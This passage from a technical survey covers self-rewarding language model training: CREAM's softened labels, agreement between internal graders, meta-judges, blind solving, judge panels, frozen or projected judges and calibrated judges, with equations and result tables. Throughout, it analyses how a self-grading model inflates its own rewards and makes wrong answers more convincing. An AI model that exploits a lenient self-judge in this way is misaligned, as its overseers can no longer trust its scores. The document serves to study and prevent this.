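For example, suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings differ on the order of two pairs, A and B, and D and E, and match on the other eight of the ten possible pairs. So τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the consistency rate is 0.8.

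The current model's ranking makes A the chosen answer and E the rejected one. CREAM trains on this label with weight $C$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-C$. With $m$ as the implicit reward margin, which includes the factor $\beta$, the loss on the pair is

$$\ell(m) = -C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \sigma(m) - C$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(m) = C$, so the loss is lowest at

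$$m^* = \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the margin, scaled by $\beta$, is ln 4, or about 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on the pair stops widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities once it has grown by about 14 relative to the reference model. With an ordinary label, $C$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

In practice, CREAM averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round and uses that one number for every pair. The A–E pair would have the limit ln 4 only if the average were 0.8. Softening therefore weakens right and wrong labels equally and doesn't identify the doubtful ones. Using each prompt's own $C$ gave a lower average score on Llama 3 after two rounds, 82.24 compared with 83.37 for the shared value. Wang, He and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is plausible because each prompt's rate comes from only ten pairs of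 answers.

The theory behind CREAM starts from the ordinary DPO loss and adds a term that pulls the model's predicted preference towards 50–50. If that term has strength $\lambda$, minimizing the combined loss is equivalent to training on softened labels with $C = (1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$, which is always above one half. The measured rate can fall below one half, as the table for the Llama 3 run shows.

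| Consistency rate | Where it occurs | Initial push towards the label | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | first round | −0.11 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | agreement at chance level | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | worked example | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.92 | second round | 0.42 | 2.44 |
| 1 | ordinary DPO | 0.50 | never |

In the first round, the loss therefore gave slightly more weight to the reversed labels. Wang, He and colleagues consider the initial rate acceptable, but it is a poor measure of how doubtful the labels are. The initial model has no earlier version for comparison, so its ranking uses the plain log-probability of each answer. The current model's ranking subtracts that log-probability. A high probability under the initial model therefore moves an answer up in one ranking and down in the other, so the rankings can differ even when the labels are sound.

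### Results of CREAM

The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks from the earlier comparison with the drift penalty, after two rounds of preference training. The training prompts included questions from the benchmarks' training sets, without their answers.

| | Before preference training | Ordinary loop | Fixed $C$, chosen by search | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.24 | 80.71 | 81.29 | 83.37 |
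| Llama 2 7B | 49.35 | 40.08 | 49.95 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.41 | 49.33 | not run | 57.46 |
| Llama 3 base model | 34.52 | 35.55 | not run | 42.67 |
| Llama 3, prompted judge | 80.24 | 77.17 | not run | 80.59 |

CREAM did better than the ordinary loop in every case, and it beat the added drift penalty on both models on which that penalty was tested. On Llama 2 7B, it mainly prevented damage, since the model ended only 1.2 points above its starting score. A fixed value of $C$ gave nearly the same protection there, so most of the benefit came from softening the labels rather than from measuring agreement. On Llama 3, a fixed value achieved only about a fifth of CREAM's gain over the ordinary loop, so measuring agreement seems to have mattered more.

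Wang, He and colleagues also continued the Llama 3 runs for three more rounds.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The ordinary loop lost nearly 12 points from its starting score by the fifth round. CREAM's results levelled off after the third round and then fell by about a point. At least in this run, softening the labels prevented a collapse.

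To check whether CREAM simply trains more gently, the group multiplied the DPO loss by 0.5 or 0.25. The first-round averages were 80.62 and 81.29, compared with 80.99 for the unscaled loss. This test is weak because the group used a form of Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. But the spread of about 0.7 points gives a rough idea of how much similar runs can differ. CREAM's first-round lead was no larger than this spread, but its second-round lead was larger, at 2.7 points.

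The limit on the margin may help even when labels are accurate. In one comparison using Llama 3, an outside reward model labelled the pairs with the help of the benchmarks' correct answers. The average score reached 83.09 in the first round but fell to 82.12 in the second. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 80.8% to 76.0%, while CREAM's rose to 81.7%. Overtraining on hard labels could explain the difference, although a single run isn't enough to establish that.

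### Agreement between judges that share a fault

The previous and current models are almost the same network, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If both are lenient judges, they can both rank a well-organised wrong answer above a plain correct one. If both rank longer answers higher, they can put all five answers in the same order. The consistency rate is then 1, and CREAM trains on the labels exactly as ordinary DPO would.

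Complete leniency is less of a problem. If both judges give every answer a 5, all the pairs tie, so by the formula τ is 0 and $C$ is 0.5, and training favours neither answer. CREAM can therefore respond to scores that no longer distinguish between answers, but it can't detect a bias that both judges share.

In the second round on Llama 3, the group measured an average consistency rate of 0.92, but the models' accuracy at ranking pairs with known labels was no higher than about 70%. If $C$ had been 0.7 to match that accuracy, the margin would have stopped growing at 0.85 instead of 2.44. The consistency rate also rises when the model changes less between rounds, and would be 1 if the model didn't change at all.

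A grader less closely related to the model can be better at flagging doubtful labels. On Llama 2 7B, replacing the previous model's ranking with the outside reward model's, still only to set $C$, raised the first-round average from 48.83 to 50.16. On Llama 3, the same change made almost no difference (81.58 against 81.72).

The run with a prompted judge is closest to the loop that Yuan and colleagues introduced. Without CREAM, training on the judge's labels lowered Llama 3's score by about 3 points over two rounds. With CREAM, the score dipped slightly in the first round and ended 0.35 points above the start. So softening prevented the damage from a poor judge, but the labels held little useful information for the model to learn from.

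### Comparing two graders within one model

A model trained with DPO contains two graders, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) compared the two in an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B. The judge and the implicit reward disagreed on 49.5% of newly written pairs after the first round and 52.5% after the third, about the rate expected by chance.

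Their remedy is to train the two graders to agree and to run DPO only on pairs for which both prefer the same answer. At every training step, the current model grades each pair in both ways. As a judge, it compares the two answers directly, under two prompts and in both orders, and the method averages the four results. Labels can change during a round as the model changes, whereas the standard loop sets them before training starts.

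The value of this filter depends on how good the graders are and whether they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the accuracy on the pairs where they agree is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If the first grader is 70% accurate and the second 60%, they agree on 54% of pairs, and 78% of those labels are correct. If the second grader is right only half the time, the filter discards half the pairs and leaves accuracy at 70%. If both graders make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and the filter has no effect. In the ordinary loop on Mistral 7B, the prompted judge was only about 50% accurate on RewardBench, a test for reward models, so the filter would have improved the labels little without a better judge.

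An additional loss term trains the graders to agree. Let $p$ be the probability that one grader gives to an answer being the better of the two, and $q$ the probability that the other grader gives to the same answer. If $p$ is above 0.7, the method holds it fixed and adjusts $q$. The term combines a KL divergence with an entropy, and together they simplify to

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is linear in $q$ and lowest at $q = 1$, so a grader that is 70% confident pushes the other towards complete certainty. The influence runs both ways, so two graders that share a mild mistake can make each other certain of it. CREAM instead stops a pair's influence once the model's confidence matches the consistency rate. Training the graders to agree also makes their agreement less informative, because they are no longer independent.

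The results were nevertheless good. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting scores differ slightly because the methods used different data to prepare the model for judging.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Mistral 7B, implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
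| Mistral 7B, outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| Mistral 7B, self-consistency | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted judge | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, self-consistency | 22.06% | 28.81% | 34.83% | 35.02% |

On Mistral 7B Instruct, the ordinary loop's raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, but its corrected rate ended almost where it started. The self-consistency method improved the corrected rate by 13 points, with answers of 2,161 characters. On Mistral 7B, its MT-Bench score also rose from 5.39 to 6.18. GSM8K accuracy did not improve for either model, so the evidence of progress comes from language models comparing or rating answers.

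Zhou and colleagues also found that labels on RewardBench were more accurate when the two graders agreed than when either worked alone. For Mistral 7B Instruct, accuracy on the pairs where they agreed rose over the rounds with the new method and fell in the ordinary loop. This is better evidence than the higher agreement rate, because RewardBench has its own labels to check the graders against. But the benchmark's answers did not come from the model in training, and the loop depends on how well the graders rank that model's latest answers.

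The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from agreement itself. The ordinary loop's judge scored answers one at a time on a five-point scale, while the new method's judge compared them in pairs, which avoids ties at the top of a scale, and no run changed only the judge's format. Repeating the third round on Mistral 7B without the agreement loss gave a win rate of 22.7% instead of 24.9%, and repeating it without the filter and updated labels gave 22.4%. Both versions still gained about 4 points over the second round.

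## Making the judge harder to please

Better pairs and softer labels limit the damage that a poor judge does, but they don't improve the judge. Developers can also work on the judge itself, so that it rejects more wrong answers while still accepting right ones. Simply giving lower grades doesn't achieve this.

### Training the judge to grade

In the original self-rewarding recipe, the DPO rounds contain no examples of grading, so the judge can improve only as a side effect of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds grading examples that the model produces itself. The model acts as a meta-judge, which compares two gradings of the same answer, and the method turns its choices into preference pairs as follows:

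1. The judge grades each of seven candidate answers eleven times. For each prompt, the method keeps the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
2. The meta-judge sees the prompt, that answer, the marking scheme and two of the eleven gradings, and picks the more accurate grading. It compares every pair of gradings in both orders.
3. A win from the position that the meta-judge tends to favour counts for less. If the grading shown first wins 70% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place counts 0.7.
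4. An Elo calculation, the method that ranks chess players, turns the wins into one rating per grading. The highest-rated grading becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one. The method drops the pair if the chosen grading is too long, because the meta-judge favours long gradings.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

The procedure requires many model calls. Eleven gradings form 55 pairs, so the meta-judge makes up to 110 comparisons per prompt, or 550,000 in a round of 5,000 prompts. The ordinary grading takes another 77 calls per prompt, compared with 12 in the original recipe.

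Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks pairs of answers, to stop the answers growing longer. They chose the shortest answer whose score was close to the highest and rejected the longest answer whose score was close to the lowest. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the score range counts as close. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the chosen answer can have any score from 4.2 up and the rejected answer any score up to 3.8. The score margin can then be as small as 0.4, whereas pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would give a margin of 2. Length control can therefore further reduce a margin that a lenient judge has already narrowed.

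The tiered rule kept answers shorter. In the fourth round, they averaged 2,003 characters with $\rho = 0.4$ and 2,212 without length control. In the comparison run without a meta-judge, the tiered rule gave a length-corrected win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.9% for simply discarding long answers.

With length control in both runs, the meta-judge run scored 3.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 points higher on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. The two runs used different values of $\rho$ in the last round, but the comparison run gained only 0.3 points with a value closer to the meta-judge run's.

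This lead is hard to attribute to better judging. Wu and colleagues had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers by the original model, as the loop does, and checked the picks against GPT-4's judgment.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, meta-judge run | 68.8% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, comparison run | 59.6% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 78.4% |
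| Meta-judge run's lead on AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points | 0.6 points | 3.9 points |

The agreement figures exclude ties. The judge's advantage was greatest after round 2. That judge labelled the data for round 3, yet the resulting policy led by only 0.6 points. By the end, the two judges were about equally good at this task, although only one had trained on gradings. The meta-judge may have done more to speed up the improvement than to raise its limit.

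The meta-judge is also the same network as the judge, reading the same answer with the same marking scheme, so when the judge gives a bad answer an undeserved 5, the meta-judge will often endorse that score. The selection step makes this worse because it favours answers whose scores vary, and so passes over a bad answer that gets a 5 in all eleven gradings. Even if it selected that answer, the meta-judge would have no lower grading to choose. The procedure can therefore make the judge more consistent on answers it scores unevenly, but it does little to correct scores that are consistently too high.

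In practice, the meta-judge made leniency worse. By the second round, it picked the higher of two different scores almost every time. When two gradings gave the same score, it picked the first one shown 88% of the time, up from 48%. Step 3 was meant to correct for order, but Wu and colleagues report that the remaining bias prevented further gains in the third round. That may be why the last two rounds trained only on answers.

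An outside grader is not necessarily better. When the group used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to pick the answer pairs, the model being trained had a win rate of 24.6% after one round, slightly below its starting rate. The group suspects that the reward model favoured long answers.

### Answering before judging

A judge that reads an answer first tends to follow the answer's reasoning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests whether a judge does better when it must reach its own answer before using the one it is given. The test used Qwen3-4B on the wrong answers from the hidden-answer audit, in which self-rewarding training had made errors more convincing.

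| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Judge the answer | 89% |
| Recompute the solution and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer, then compare | 1.2% |

All three versions showed the judge the same answers to 128 questions. Telling it to recompute helped only a little, probably because it could still copy the reasoning it had just read. Making it write down its own answer first removed nearly all the false acceptances. A Llama 3.1 8B judge improved in the same way, its discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

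The strictest version, blind solving, hides the candidate answer from the judge. The judge solves the question itself, and a program accepts the candidate only if the two final answers match. On all 1,319 test questions, this method accepted 1.0% of the wrong answers written after training and 97% of the right ones.

Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward, with the same loop and three random seeds. The reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds, so the true false-acceptance rate is probably below 1%. However, accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding exact matches to the known answers had raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so this training recipe could teach the model little even with near-perfect labels.

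The judge's own ability limits how well the method can work. Blind solving accepts a wrong candidate only if the judge arrives at the same wrong answer, which requires the judge to be wrong too. If $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, the share of wrong answers it accepts satisfies

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions, so $f$ could be at most 7%. A judge that was told to recompute still accepted 71.9%, far above that bound, so it can't have reached its answers independently.

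A weak solver gains little from writing its own solution first. At $s = 0.3$, the judge can still accept up to 70% of wrong answers under the bound, and it also rejects every right answer that it can't reproduce. Zhou found a similar pattern on programming problems. Each judge chose its favourite of 16 programs, and Zhou measured how far the share of favourites it called correct exceeded the share that worked. Writing a solution first cut this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

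A self-rewarding loop has a further problem because the solver and the policy are the same model. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If the judge solves the question in the same way as the policy, it accepts the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. On average, the reward for an answer then equals the model's own probability of giving it, so training strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is correct. The experiment avoided this problem because the policy had to answer almost without reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while the judge's own solutions were right 93% of the time. A loop whose policy already reasons at full strength lacks this gap in accuracy between policy and judge.

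One way to get a gap is to use a different model as the solver. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the solver, training did not inflate the grades with any of three seeds. When Gemma was its own ordinary judge, the grades rose with two of those seeds. But a loop with an outside solver is no longer purely self-rewarding.

Blind solving also requires answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Two good complaint letters will rarely share a sentence, so a judge that wrote its own could not check another letter by matching the two. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a marking scheme or a set of executable tests before it reads the answer, but leaves this to future work. Blind solving is therefore best suited to questions that have a definite answer nobody has recorded.

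### Adding more judges

A panel is the more familiar way to make a judge stricter. Zhou combined Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-rewarding training, the panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average across three runs. In the mildest run, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers and only about 64% of the right ones. Compared with Qwen3-4B alone, the panel rejected about 35 percentage points more of the wrong answers but also about 33 points more of the right ones, so it was hardly better at telling them apart.

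Panels help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Let $q_i(v)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer of plausibility $v$. If every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(v)\,q_2(v)\,q_3(v)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q_1(v)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(v)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(v)]$$

The left side is the rate at which the panel accepts wrong answers, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges' errors were unrelated. Before training, the three judges separately accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. With unrelated errors, 24% would have passed all three, but 44% did, so the three model families already shared many of their blind spots.

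Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the policy's wrong answers to accepting 85%. Accuracy did not change. A panel needs three gradings per answer, while blind solving needs one full solution per question, which can be reused for every candidate answer.

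### Freezing the judge or updating it slowly

If training on answers damages the judge, the simplest protection is to keep a copy of the original model and use it for all grading. This requires either memory for a second set of weights or time to swap weights in and out. It also prevents the judge from improving. In the earlier frozen-judge control on safety prompts, that loss was small and the protection against corrupted labels was large.

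Freezing the judge worked less well when Zhu and colleagues favoured training prompts on which the model's grades disagreed most with those of GPT-5. With a frozen judge, the answer quality of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 86.6% to 79.4% over three rounds. A developer who selects hard prompts could create a similar mix by accident, since the judge often grades these badly.

Nearly all of that loss came in the first round, when quality dropped to 79.1%. A frozen judge and a live one are the same model in that round, so freezing can't prevent damage from the judge's original errors. Freezing only stops the judge from getting worse afterwards, and it seems to have done that here. On Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of altered prompts, the frozen judge was the best defence tested. Quality fell from 89.9% to 87.7% with the frozen judge, and to 74.5% with the ordinary loop.

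A judge that follows the policy at a distance might combine stability with improvement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested this idea in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a teacher that supplies answers instead of grades. For each question, the teacher writes eight solutions and the most common final answer becomes the label. The policy writes eight solutions of its own and earns a reward for each one that matches. After every step $k$, the teacher's weights move a little towards the policy's:

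$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)} = \alpha_k\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}^{(k)}$$

The coefficient $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 towards 1, so the teacher changes fastest at the start. On this schedule, the original model still makes up a little over a fifth of the teacher after 300 steps.

The table gives accuracy after training on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems.

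| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Current policy's majority | 78.6 | 91.7 | 42.8 | 71.0 |
| Teacher that never changes | 78.0 | 88.4 | 45.0 | 76.7 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 49.8 | 78.6 |
| Known answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 49.4 | 78.2 |

The slowly updated teacher beat both the fixed teacher and the policy's own majority answers in every column. Compared with the majority answers, the fixed teacher helped Llama and slightly hurt Qwen, so freezing the teacher is not reliably better than letting the labels follow the policy. With Qwen, training on known answers still did clearly better on harder problems.

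Zhang and colleagues also tried taking each label from the current policy's answers to a reworded version of the question. Training with those labels was stable on one dataset but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which suggests that the delay matters more than rewording the question. The teacher roughly doubles the number of solutions to generate, but it needs little extra memory because it replaces a reference model that the training method would keep anyway.

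The experiment supports slow updating in general, but it used a majority vote rather than a prompted judge. A majority vote can't be lenient, because it accepts only one answer per question. A slowly updated teacher also still picks up the policy's errors, just later, and none of these studies tested one as the grader in a DPO loop.

### Removing the part of an update that changes verdicts

The projection defence of Zhu and colleagues keeps one live model but restrains how far training on answers can shift its judging. Before the loop starts, the developer collects 16 questions with answers from the initial model, called probes. For each probe, the verdict score measures how strongly the judge leans towards a positive verdict:

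$$\ell_i(\theta) = \log P_\theta(\text{safe} \mid x_i, y_i) - \log P_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x_i, y_i)$$

At the start of each round, the method computes the gradient of every verdict score. Together, these 16 gradients span the directions in which a small change of parameters would change the verdicts on the probes. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions. Whenever the optimiser proposes a step $\Delta$, the method applies

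$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^\top\Delta$$

The term $QQ^\top\Delta$ is the part of the step that would affect the verdicts, and $\alpha$ is the share of it to remove. Suppose a step would change two parameters by 3 and 4, and only the first affects the verdicts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the parameters change by 1.5 and 4 instead. To a first approximation, this halves the shift in every probe's verdict score. The rest of the step is applied in full. The method requires no outside labels.

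Zhu and colleagues compared the defence with a frozen judge and two controls to check that it does more than shrink the training steps. One control used steps of the same size in the ordinary direction. The other removed randomly chosen directions instead. The table gives answer quality after three rounds on the altered prompts.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.6% | 89.9% |
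| Same step sizes, ordinary direction | 67.3% | 79.4% |
| Random directions removed | 66.2% | 79.9% |
| Frozen judge | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Projection defence | 81.7% | 85.2% |

The choice of directions clearly matters. This method and the frozen judge perform about equally overall, with each ahead on one model by about 2.4 points, and the results come from single runs.

On unaltered prompts, the ordinary loop on Llama 3.2 3B collapsed to 45.4%. With the projection defence, the loop ended at 84.4%, down from 88.6% at the start. CREAM, which softens labels, ended at 56.4% in the same setting. On the three models whose ordinary loops were stable, the defence lowered final quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

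The defence adds about 2.4% to the time per round and raises peak memory from 66 to 70 GB on the GPU and from 2 to 15 GB on the host computer. Processing 128 probes instead of 16 took over eight times as long and improved quality by only 1.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes work better when they come from the task the model is training on. Safety probes added 10.7 points on safety prompts, but only about 3 points when the model trained on general knowledge or science questions.

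However, the defence doesn't distinguish good changes in the judge from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to classify the parts of the updates that the defence removed. On altered prompts, 76% of the removed part (by squared size) would have made the judging worse and 15% would have made it better. On unaltered prompts, the harmful share was 40% and the beneficial 45%. Removing all of the verdict-changing part, instead of half, therefore lowered quality by 1.4 points on unaltered prompts and raised it by 0.3 points on altered ones.

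Projection doesn't repair a judge that starts out lenient, because it slows the judge's recovery as much as its decline. The published version also relies on the verdict being one of two fixed phrases. A five-point scale would need a different verdict score, and a judge that reasons before grading would be harder to protect, because training could change the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

### Calibrated judges

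A judge is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model with such a judge. They work at FuturixAI, the company that built it. The judge is a 27B model with an extra output layer that returns a probability for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. It sees the two options in both orders, and the method averages the results. A final correction then adjusts the averaged probability $p$:

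$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze the judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with four different rewards, changing nothing else.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same 27B base model | 75.5% |
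| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

As a reward, the calibrated judge did as well as the known answers, and the random reward shows that training alone didn't cause the gain. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the lead over the ordinary judge could be chance, since each reward had one run. The ordinary judge had received the same correction, so the comparison mainly tests the extra output layer. On the policy's own answers, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 7 percentage points for the calibrated judge and 14 for the ordinary one. Neither judge became more generous during training.

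The judge's calibration did not carry over to harder problems. On the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Training on these problems with the judge raised accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers but did not test this. A self-reward loop would face the same problem whenever the policy's answers became different from those used to fit the correction.

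This judge was frozen and roughly fifteen times the size of the policy, so the result is weak evidence about a model that grades itself. Calibration would also have less effect in a standard DPO loop than in reinforcement learning, because for any positive $a$ the correction does not change the order of the scores or the preference pairs. It would matter only if the loop used the size of the scores, for example to drop pairs below a minimum margin or to decide how much to soften a label.
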